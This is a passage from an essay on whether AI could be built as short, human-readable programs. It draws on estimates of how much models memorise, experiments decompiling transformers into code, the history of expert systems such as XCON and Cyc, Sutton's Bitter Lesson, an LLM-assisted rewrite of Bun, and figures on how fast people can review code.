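Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and contain a known amount of information. The models memorised more until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised capacity by less than 10 percent. The difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter is not surprising, since they measured facts that a model could learn from varied wording, while Morris and colleagues measured exact sequences.

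### Converting bits into lines of code

At 50 bytes a line, these estimates give programs of very different lengths.

| What the estimate covers | Information | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English, best guess | 1.5 megabytes | 30,000 |
| The same, full range | 0.1 to 5 megabytes | 2,000 to 100,000 |
| An adult's whole memory | 125 megabytes | 2.5 million |
| 8 billion parameters at 2 bits each | 2 gigabytes | 40 million |
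| 8 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 gigabytes | 72 million |

A determined team could check 30,000 lines, so the lowest estimates don't rule out a compact program. A program of 40 million lines would be orders of magnitude too long to check.

The figures for networks are upper limits on what a task needs. Capacity is the most a network can store, and much of what a language model stores is irrelevant to any one job. A program that handles conversations about rail travel does not need celebrity birthdays or the wording of old software licences. Not everything in a network is a memorised detail. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more ordinary text than the models could memorise, the models stored less about individual passages and began to learn reusable patterns.

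But the conversion also makes programs look shorter than they would be, because it counts every bit of source code as new information. Readable code repeats many names, keywords and punctuation marks. In the biography data, for example, one person's name and attributes carry about 75 bits of information, but written out as "Anya Briar Forger, 1996-10-02, Princeton, MIT, Communications, Meta", they take up nearly 70 bytes, or more than 500 bits. Code with the same density of information would need about seven times as many lines as the table gives, or around 280 million for the 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. The 30,000 lines for a speaker's knowledge of English would become about 210,000.

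Nobody has measured how much of a model's capacity open conversation needs. A program for it could be far shorter than 40 million lines, but a 30,000-line program would have to omit more than 99.9 percent of what the network can hold, even before allowing for repetitive code.

### Taking the facts out

The most obvious thing to remove is factual knowledge, which a program can look up instead. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that this would make the program much smaller. It models text as the product of a fixed system of syntax and a growing stock of knowledge. After N sentences, the amount of syntax to learn has almost stopped rising, while the amount of knowledge grows roughly as N^α, for some α between 0 and 1. If α were one half, a hundred times more text would bring ten times more knowledge to store. But the model assumes the split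 between syntax and knowledge, so it can't show that real language divides so neatly.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested the division on real models by putting 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure, to models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Reasoning cannot produce the year a small football club was founded. Even someone who knows the year is between 1500 and 2025 needs another 9 bits to identify it.

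By one estimate, the number of parameters a model needs for a given performance on general benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If the number needed to store facts had fallen at the same rate, scores on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. Across 100 models, he found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among 93 models, differences in size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. The 91 percent probably overstates how closely scores follow size, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The lack of improvement over time is stronger evidence that engineering can't reduce the space that facts take up.

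*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a related trade-off. When a model with fixed memory stores more independent facts, it has information relevant to more questions but stores each fact less accurately. An external store avoids this trade-off because it can grow without enlarging the network.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses the term "cognitive core" for a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for problem-solving ability. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that such a model could run constantly on a phone and handle an email about an unfamiliar subject using a short summary from a search. He thinks this would be several orders of magnitude cheaper than using a model with built-in knowledge of the subject.

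Small models have become very good at some kinds of reasoning. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters performs comparably to much larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on difficult mathematics and programming problems. It proposes that this is possible because reasoning with checkable answers compresses well, while open-domain knowledge and general-purpose abilities depend more on a model's size. Comforting a friend and deciding what a vague request means are general-purpose abilities. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from problems with definite answers.

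Goedecke himself raises the main objection, that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. Suppose a tenant writes, "The landlord says the boiler is my problem now." A program can look up the law on repairs, but only after it has recognised a legal dispute in a sentence that mentions no law. It also has to guess from "now" that something changed recently. Word meanings raise the same difficulty. They make up 96 percent of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, and moving them into a dictionary would not help much, because the program would still have to understand the definitions.

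Karpathy argued in 2024 that training data mix examples of thinking with knowledge, so a model that learns one also learns the other. He expects models to grow before they shrink, because it takes a large model to rewrite the training data so that a small one can learn mainly to think. Skalse's plan also has a large model prepare its own smaller replacement, but in Karpathy's version the replacement is another network. Three billion parameters at 2 bits each take up 750 megabytes, equivalent to 15 million lines of code. A laptop could easily run a core of that size, but it would be far too large to check.

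### Turning a network back into a program

Researchers have turned some trained networks into short programs, though these networks were much smaller than Karpathy's core. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations match the steps inside a transformer, such as gathering information from earlier positions in a text.

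The method first rewrites the network as a program that does exactly the same thing, provided that a simplification of one type of layer holds. This program can be enormous because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then deletes every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "find the same symbol". Huang and colleagues counted the result as a success if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, the program made the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

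One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its exact translation ran to 16,201,616 lines, which the method cut to three. The short program computes each character's share of the string, turns the shares into scores, and picks the highest. A network's apparent size can therefore be millions of times the length of the program it runs. For sorting, the method recovered a program that repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the current one.

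The method's success depended largely on whether the network had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, a network still worked on the longer strings. The method produced short programs for all eight and failed on the other three. They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks handled longer strings in 14 of these, and the method succeeded on nine of the 14 and on none of the other three.

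The successes show that training can find a short program and that researchers can extract it. But as in the Stanford project, people already knew that each task had a short program, so the successes are weak evidence about conversation. The failures may be more relevant. If a network has learned a collection of special cases, as language models seem to have done for idioms and rare facts, there is no short program for the method to extract. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data vary so much in grammar and world knowledge.

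A large vocabulary can also make these programs very long, because a single line can contain a table with a row and a column for every symbol. A person can take in such a table at a glance if there are only a few dozen symbols. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one table would have 2.5 billion entries. A three-line program could be larger than the network it came from, unless its tables followed simple patterns.

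Huang and colleagues think that language models may still contain short programs for some algorithmic tasks. One of the programs they recovered copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and repeating whatever followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism in full-sized language models. The method Huang and colleagues used might therefore recover readable code for copying or counting from a language model, though not for the rest of its behaviour, but they have not yet tried it on one.

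## What stopped expert systems

Programmers wrote expert systems by asking skilled people how they did their jobs. The labour that Skalse blames was a real problem, but the record of the best-known systems points to three others: rules changed one another's effects, inputs fell outside the field the rules covered, and a lot of necessary knowledge was too obvious for anyone to mention.

### From facts to a conclusion

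Suppose a program for diagnosing sick plants has three rules:

1. If the leaves are yellow between green veins, the plant is short of a mineral.
2. If the plant is short of a mineral and the youngest leaves turned yellow first, the mineral is iron.
3. If the mineral is iron and the soil is alkaline, recommend making the soil more acidic.

A gardener enters three facts: the leaves are yellow between green veins, the youngest ones turned first, and the soil is alkaline. The program stores these facts and compares them with the conditions of every rule. At first only rule 1 matches, because rules 2 and 3 each need a fact that nobody has entered. Rule 1 adds that the plant is short of a mineral. Now rule 2 matches and adds that the mineral is iron, which allows rule 3 to produce the recommendation. The program then stops because no rule can add anything new.

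If the gardener asks why, the program can print the three rules in the order it used them. A botanist can accept or reject each rule without knowing how to program, and can add a rule about magnesium anywhere in the list. This is close to ideal for someone who wants AI that people can check.

### What experts remember only when they see a mistake

MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on treating infections, took its rules from medical specialists. It performed well within its narrow field but stayed in research medicine, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history of expert systems in industry. XCON, originally called R1, made expert systems a commercial success. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check customers' orders and work out where each component should go. DEC let its customers choose from hundreds of components,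 so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Before XCON, DEC had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

*The Formative Years*, John McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes a prototype he built in about three months from two manuals and conversations with a DEC engineer. The prototype had some 250 rules and could configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder orders, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. The 500 new rules for special situations were twice as many as the basic task had required.

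The experts could not list those special situations from memory, so McDermott had to run the program on real orders and show them the results. An expert who saw a bad layout could explain what was wrong with it and would usually remember several related cases, each of which became another rule. For two parts of the job, the experts swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures, but the experts had left things out.

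The difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts is known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. But for a task the size of XCON's, interviewing the experts took little effort. XCON reached its formal test in less than one person-year, and the six experts who examined its work on 50 orders found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

The bigger disappointment came when factories began to use the program. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused roughly two-fifths of the reports, affecting about 16 percent of all orders. The rest were false alarms or came from errors in the component data or in how orders were entered. DEC had expected the program to get at least 90 percent of orders right by then. McDermott said it fell short because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

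Besides needing the experts' time, the developers therefore had to wait for unusual orders to arrive, because nobody thought of the missing rules until then. An LLM can write a rule in seconds, but it still needs a source of information about the case.

### How a new rule can disable an old one

Suppose a program for configuring computers has two rules:

- If a disk drive has no place yet, put it in the main cabinet.
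- If the main cabinet contains a disk drive, add a second fan.

The manufacturer then introduces a drive that is too big for the main cabinet, and a programmer adds a third rule:

- If a disk drive has no place yet and it is the big model, put it in a separate cabinet.

When a customer orders the big drive, the first and third rules both match. McDermott wrote XCON in a language that would apply the third, because it gives priority to the rule that tests more facts. The drive goes into a separate cabinet, and the first rule no longer applies because the drive now has a place. But the main cabinet contains no drive, so the fan rule doesn't apply either, and the big drive overheats.

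Nobody edited the fan rule, and each of the three rules looks correct by itself. To prevent the fault, the programmer would have had to know that the fan rule depended on the first rule's choice of cabinet.

McDermott deliberately used this preference for specific rules because it lets a programmer add an exception without rewriting the general rule. It often worked well. When DEC wanted XCON to follow special instructions from particular customers, his team added about 100 rules and changed almost none of the existing ones. So interactions between rules did not stop the program from growing.

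Adding knowledge bit by bit made the program harder to understand. McDermott found that it had become convoluted, with many rules in places where one general rule would do. In 1980 he and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting it. The new version could do slightly more with 500 rules than the old one could with 750, but within six months it had grown to 850 rules.

*R1 And Beyond*, by Stephen Polit, who worked at DEC, recounts how the company took the program over from the university and gives some later figures. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports the size the program had reached after seven years.

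| Date | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

One rule that McDermott prints in full has eight conditions. If a typical rule took ten lines, the roughly 6,200 rules in the 1987 version of XCON would have filled about 62,000 lines. A large team might have managed to check them all once, but about half the rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Any full review would have been out of date before the reviewers finished it.

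Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but considered the program harder and harder to change. DEC designed a new programming language, RIME, largely to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Some of this maintenance work came from product changes rather than interactions. DEC kept changing its products, and any program that configured them would have needed updating. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Interactions make each update harder, because someone has to work out what else it will affect, but the published figures don't separate the effects of interactions from those of product changes.

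### Advice from outside the field

Some weedkillers also turn leaves yellow between the veins. A gardener who accidentally sprayed a plant with one could answer all the plant program's questions truthfully and still get advice about soil. The program has no rule about weedkiller and cannot detect that one is missing.

AI researchers call expert systems brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that these systems suit one particular task and often give no indication of where their knowledge ends. Their example is MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. A specialist in infections can usually tell when a patient has another kind of illness and should see a different doctor, but a program with rules only about infections can't make that judgement unless someone writes rules for it too.

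Bobrow and colleagues also describe a trade-off that helps explain why these systems had few ways to handle unfamiliar cases. Most practical systems contained ready-made tactics from experts. Reasoning from basic facts in very small steps might have helped, but it was usually too slow for large problems on the computers of the time. Faster computers have eased that constraint, though someone would still have to supply the basic facts.

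XCON was brittle even within its own field. Early versions laid out a computer's cabinets in a straight line regardless of the size of the customer's room, so they couldn't always give the right cable lengths. The program also added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons DEC had wanted it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this feature. About 20 percent of orders were incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could while it asked the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagrams for those orders showed a computer that the factory wasn't going to build.

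The correction took less than a person-month. Mistakes like these were tolerable in XCON because technicians had to build a physical computer from its output and quickly noticed when something was wrong. A person who asks for medical advice may have no comparable way to notice a mistake.

### Cyc and the facts too obvious to write down

Douglas Lenat thought brittleness had a single cause, which was that programs lacked common sense. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall" for this reason. The following year he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge.

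*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the everyday knowledge its program needed. People have to be awake to eat. They can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their writers assume readers already know them, so the program couldn't look them up there.

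Common sense matters even for reading a single sentence. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are.

Lenat planned to write roughly a million statements by hand. He expected Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to acquire more through reading and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. He knew there was little chance of success but saw no alternative. By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly a million hand-written statements about 100,000 concepts.

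General rules saved a lot of work. Cyc's developers handled about a thousand occupations with one rule, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a type of the other, and about a thousand statements like "Surgeons are doctors". Writing a separate statement for each unrelated pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons, would have taken around a million statements.

Exceptions were harder to deal with. The rule that one can see another person's nose but not their heart fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. Lenat's team therefore assigned each statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and everyone is healthy. To use a statement in a different context, the program had to carry over any assumptions that the two contexts didn't share. By 1995 most of the daily work was creating and extending hundreds of specialised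 contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and supermarkets, and nobody could say how many more the program would need.

The interaction problem also returned. The Cyc team originally gave every statement a number for how certain it was. Lenat describes how builders of expert systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place of such numbers so that one rule narrowly overrides another. With dozens of people choosing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme becomes unmanageable. The team replaced most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion was more likely than another.

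A reader's comment on the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recalls a 1993 documentary in which Lenat said Cyc had generated a question about whether a man named Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Cyc contained the fact that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the electric shaver in Fred's hand as part of him. Each fact or rule behind the question might have looked reasonable to the person who wrote it.

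Lenat expected Cyc to take over from people writing rules by hand by reading and learning for itself, but this never happened on the scale he had hoped. Yuxi Liu's essay on the project's history, *Cyc*, gives the totals after 40 years as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. The number of rules was 30 times the number of statements in the original plan, and the labour was 20 times what Lenat reported in 1995. Liu found no evidence that the system had achieved general intelligence. But he describes Cycorp, the company behind it, as secretive and insular, so outsiders had little opportunity to test it.

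Even if Cyc had worked, its size would be a problem for someone who wants a compact program. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read 30 million rules once, without considering how any two of them interact.

Cyc could do some useful things. A 1995 prototype searched databases for impossible records, such as employees hired before they were born. By 2016 the Cleveland Clinic was working with Lucid, a company that sold Cyc's technology, to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to explain its choices step by step, which is the sort of explanation Skalse wants from a medical program. But to get it, the developers had to add new medical information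 and build a new interface, even though Cyc already contained three decades of general knowledge.

In a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu argues that all the known commercial uses of Cyc relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offered, and that Cyc's supposed intelligence gave it no visible advantage.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus judges Cyc more kindly in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calling it a ground-breaking experiment that "never fully gelled" rather than a success or a failure. He points out that very few AI companies have lasted 40 years, and he expects the project to look more important as AI progresses. Staying in business shows that customers found the product useful, but making a useful product is much easier than achieving common sense.

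Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, also agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat's basic premise that AI needs a large amount of knowledge about the world, but he treats how to encode and use it as a separate question. Lenat's answer to that question now looks weaker. He argued that statistics about words could not settle who "they" are in the sentence about the police, yet language models now routinely handle such sentences after learning from text, without anyone writing down the relevant facts. The models still have to store what they learn, so Lenat was probably right about how much a program has to know. That part of his argument counts against compact programs.

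### Where written rules still work

For years, XCON was worth the work DEC put into it. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated 25 million dollars a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University. The notes don't explain how anyone calculated the savings, but DEC kept paying people to maintain the program, which suggests that it found the benefits real.

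PROSE, AT&T's system for configuring telephone equipment, avoided some of XCON's difficulties. Its developers took most of the rules from official engineering documents, which already listed the parts customers could order and when each part was allowed. Product experts could read the rules with a little help and correct them. The language the developers used for the rules also checked them for contradictions, sometimes before the program ran. Preparing a factory order for the first product had generally taken 7 to 14 days, and PROSE could do it at the push of a button.

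This product had perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations, but, as with sorting, the large number of inputs was not an obstacle. Some of PROSE's rules existed only because the marketing department wanted them, and a program can apply arbitrary rules like these as long as someone has written them down.

Tax and benefits offices also run written rules as code, and banks use them to screen credit applications. Some of the old expert-system industry moved into this kind of work. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, Neuron Data, which had sold expert-system software, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Neuron Data's technology continued to be used in rules engines, programs that apply a company's written policies.

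In all these fields, someone has the authority to decide the right answer. DEC's engineers determine which parts are compatible, and a legislature determines who pays which rate of tax. If the rules don't cover a case, the same people can write a new rule, which is correct because they decided it. A new rule can't settle what a friend should say after a funeral in the same way, because no one has the authority to decide that.

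The inputs also arrive in a limited vocabulary. XCON received part numbers, and a tax program receives amounts in labelled boxes. People have already done much of the interpretation before the program starts. A benefits program can apply a different rate to couples with one line of code, but an official may first have to decide whether two people who share a flat and a bank account are a couple.

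## The bitter lesson, and what changes when a model writes the code

Expert systems fit a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers write what they know about a subject into a program, the program improves for a while, and then one with less built-in knowledge and more computing power outperforms it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from this pattern that researchers should stop building their own knowledge into AI.

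"The Bitter Lesson", a two-page essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, is an obvious objection to any plan for readable AI. It makes claims about both which methods work best and what minds contain, but only the claim about minds bears directly on whether a compact program exists.

### Which methods win, and what minds contain

Sutton argues from history that search and learning beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run, because they can use more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words, speech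 sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Researchers in computer vision used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but networks that learn what to look for have replaced those programs.

The winning program can still be short. Sutton calls the search-based approach to chess simpler than the methods it beat, and the core of a chess search fits on a page. The history is a reason to doubt programs full of expert knowledge, but not short programs that do a lot of computation.

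Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, because these belong to an arbitrary outside world whose complexity is endless. If he is right, a program that handles them as well as people do has to be long. He wants programmers to write only the methods for discovering this complexity. Those methods can be short, but a reviewer who read them would learn as little about the finished system as they would learn about a language model from its training code.

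Sutton's examples are weak evidence for the claim about minds. Everything in chess and Go follows from a page of rules, so their difficulty doesn't come from an arbitrary outside world. Speech and vision are better examples, because accents and lighting vary in ways that no rulebook determines. But the programs that lost in those fields contained only what researchers had managed to write down, so their failure doesn't rule out a better short description.

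Sutton also expects learning methods to find "good approximations" of the world's complexity. Skalse's plan also needs only an approximation, but Sutton doesn't estimate how long an adequate one would be. Attempts to measure what speakers and networks store are rough but more relevant to estimating that length.

### Where built-in knowledge helped

Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so it can recognise a cat in the left corner as easily as one in the right. People built this simple idea about space into the network. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply from the following week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that learning the idea from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

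Brooks thinks people still supply knowledge, but now through network design and labels on training data instead of hand-written rules. He cites a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. A programmer could add this rule in one line, but applying it requires the sign's real colour. Brooks explains that the relationship between real colours and the colours in a camera image is so complex that the network had not learned it from tens of millions of training images.

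A few well-chosen lines of code can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn, but they may still depend on something nobody knows how to write. The knowledge in the labels doesn't help a reviewer, because it is spread over millions of examples.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, contained more human knowledge than Sutton's account suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged each one by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on chess expertise. For example, a pawn normally blocks the rook behind it, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of one with a clear path. This feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Many others came from experts' analysis of games that earlier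 versions had lost, much as XCON's rules came from its mistakes.

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess without any such features. Nielsen guesses that its method would have lost to Deep Blue on 1997 computers, and he complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. He also notes that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. It would then apply more to tact than to tax rules, which are easy to express that way.

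*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a 2025 blog post, argues that Sutton's examples all have clear goals and plenty of data. A chess program either wins or it doesn't, whereas most organisations struggle to define what they want. Conversation has no agreed goal either, but language models learned it by predicting the next token, a substitute goal that a computer can score on any text. Hand-written rules for language therefore faced competition from learned models despite the lack of a clear goal.

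### Growing a program by pull request

Segerie and Gédéon don't think constructability, their plan for building AI in plain code, conflicts with Sutton's lesson. Under the plan, which they also call "AI safety via pull request", an LLM would propose one change at a time to a readable program. Each proposed change is a pull request, and automatic tests, simulations and reviewers would determine whether it became part of the code. Small neural networks could do narrow jobs where plain code was not yet good enough.

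They read Sutton's lesson as requiring computation and search but not deep learning. An LLM that writes code can use both, since more computing power lets it propose and test more programs. This answers the historical claim well, but not the claim about minds, because more search cannot shorten the shortest adequate program.

Their best evidence that a program can improve without growing is the chess engine Stockfish. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the standard rating formula, the old version would score about 1 percent of the points against the new one. Stockfish was far stronger than any human before it began using deep learning in 2020, so a compact program could do something most people would have called intelligent.

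Chess suits this method unusually well, because a computer can test a change by playing thousands of games and counting the wins. Even so, plain code lost its lead. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Stockfish's human-designed way of judging positions was holding it back by 2019. Its developers replaced this with a trained network hundreds of times smaller than the one in its rival Leela, and Stockfish then beat Leela decisively. The hybrid can run on a phone, which counts against simply making networks bigger. But the network replaced the part of Stockfish that had contained readable chess knowledge.

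Segerie and Gédéon also cite two systems in which LLMs write code. Eureka writes reward functions, short formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during training, and its formulas outperform those of human experts. The formula is readable, but the robot's controller is still a network that learned from it. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing functions for new skills as it goes. Segerie and Gédéon would check all such functions before an agent could use any, and remove dangerous ones like "Combat humans". The agent then couldn't learn new skills when it met something unexpected.

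They also roughly estimate how long a program with general ability would be. Someone who learned one new concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at 10 lines each. They find this encouraging because Apple's macOS operating system is about as long. The comparison suggests that people and LLMs could write such a program, but nobody works out what macOS will do by reading all of it. The estimate also assumes that any concept fits into 10 lines, which seems plausible for "triangle", but "sarcasm" would need many more.

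Segerie and Gédéon call the main uncertainty "non-connectionism scalability". Connectionist systems are networks of many simple units whose connections store what the network has learned. The question is how general and human-like performance can become in a more modular and explainable system. They leave it open and admit that even beating AlphaZero at Go with plain code might be extremely difficult.

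In their own experiment, they tried to recognise one category of photographs, mostly daisies, by combining small networks according to a readable plan. One network detected petals, another detected the central disk, and a third combined these to recognise flower heads. The full system was right on 76 percent of a test set in which half the images belonged to the category, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. A single network trained in the ordinary way scored 92 percent, making a third as many mistakes.

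It isn't clear how fair this comparison was, because the post gives the maximum size of each small network as 1,000 neurons in one place and 1,000 parameters in another. A network with 1,000 parameters is much smaller than one with 1,000 neurons. Segerie and Gédéon also had to sort pieces of images into petals, disks and so on by hand for training, because the AI models they had hoped to use were too unreliable.

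Another part of the experiment is more relevant to language. Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, built a map of how visible features combine into objects, and extended it to fit each training image. The map grew in proportion to the number of images. Segerie and Gédéon worried that it could become unmanageable, and suggested having Claude reorganise it regularly. Krotov and colleagues found that such reorganising can work well or badly, depending on whether it deletes important exceptions. One commenter thought the project needed a demonstration with text, and suggested starting with a tiny model that writes children's stories.

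A commenter under Skalse's post expected edge cases to break hand-written rules. The commenter granted that readable rules would help people understand a failure afterwards, but doubted that this would make the program more robust. Skalse blamed the labour of writing rules by hand, and guessed that an afternoon of fine-tuning GPT-2 could give similar performance to Watson, which had taken experts four years.

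Both could be right. Cheap labour lets a team get to rare cases sooner, and an LLM can also help find them. XCON's developers had to wait for unusual orders, whereas a programmer can ask an LLM for thousands of unusual requests and a good reply to each. But every case that needs its own rule still makes the program longer.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Labour costs much less than it did when Skalse wrote his post. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript. Zig leaves programmers to decide when to free each piece of memory, and many of Bun's bugs came from freeing memory too early, twice or never. Rust detects many such mistakes before the program runs.

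Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Once the new program ran, the copies fixed it until no tests failed. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

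Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in presenting the result favourably. But the new version is clearly in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Few programming jobs come with such a complete specification. Every file Claude had to write had an existing counterpart that showed what the new file should do. Bun's tests also made more than a million checks, and they worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Even so, Sumner reports 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust left out both the check and the instruction in the version for users.

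Open conversation has no old program to translate and no test that settles whether a reply is right. The nearest substitute is the LLM itself, so a team could send millions of messages to both the LLM and the new program and compare the replies. But two good replies to the same message may have hardly a word in common, so something has to judge whether the program's reply is as good as the LLM's. If another LLM does the judging, people have to trust that network's standards, and Skalse's plan was meant to avoid the need to trust a network.

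### How fast people can read code

Sumner's change added about a million lines to Bun. He read a lot of the new code next to the original and checked that the reviewing copies of Claude were catching discrepancies, but he relied mostly on the tests and those reviews for his confidence in the code. Relying on them is reasonable for Bun, where a fault usually means a crash or a wrong result that someone can report. It would be a poor way to look for a backdoor, which might do nothing until it received a particular input.

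AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes how 50 developers at Cisco reviewed 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they looked at more than 200 lines at once or read too fast. The article recommends reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time, and suggests that a reviewer who exceeds 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold Cisco its review software analysed the data, but finding that careful reading is slow doesn't obviously serve its interests. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that Cisco's engineers got their best results at about 300 lines an hour or less.

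At that speed, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need the following times to read some of the programs and estimates discussed so far.

| Program | Lines of code | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, before it used a network | 14,000 | 47 hours |
| An adult's knowledge of English, best guess | 30,000 | 100 hours |
| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | 1.3 years |
| 8 billion parameters at 2 bits each | 40 million | 67 years |
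| Segerie and Gédéon's 10 million concepts | 100 million | 167 years |

These times are optimistic, because nobody can review code carefully for eight hours a day. At four hours a day, 40 million lines would take 133 years.

But a large AI company could easily afford 67 or even 133 reviewers for a year, so cost is not the main obstacle. Each of the 67 would read about 600,000 lines, and none would know what the whole program does. In the example of the computer that overheated, the person who checked the fan rule and the person who checked the rule for big drives would each have approved their part. More reviewers can divide up the reading, but someone still has to work out how the parts affect one another.

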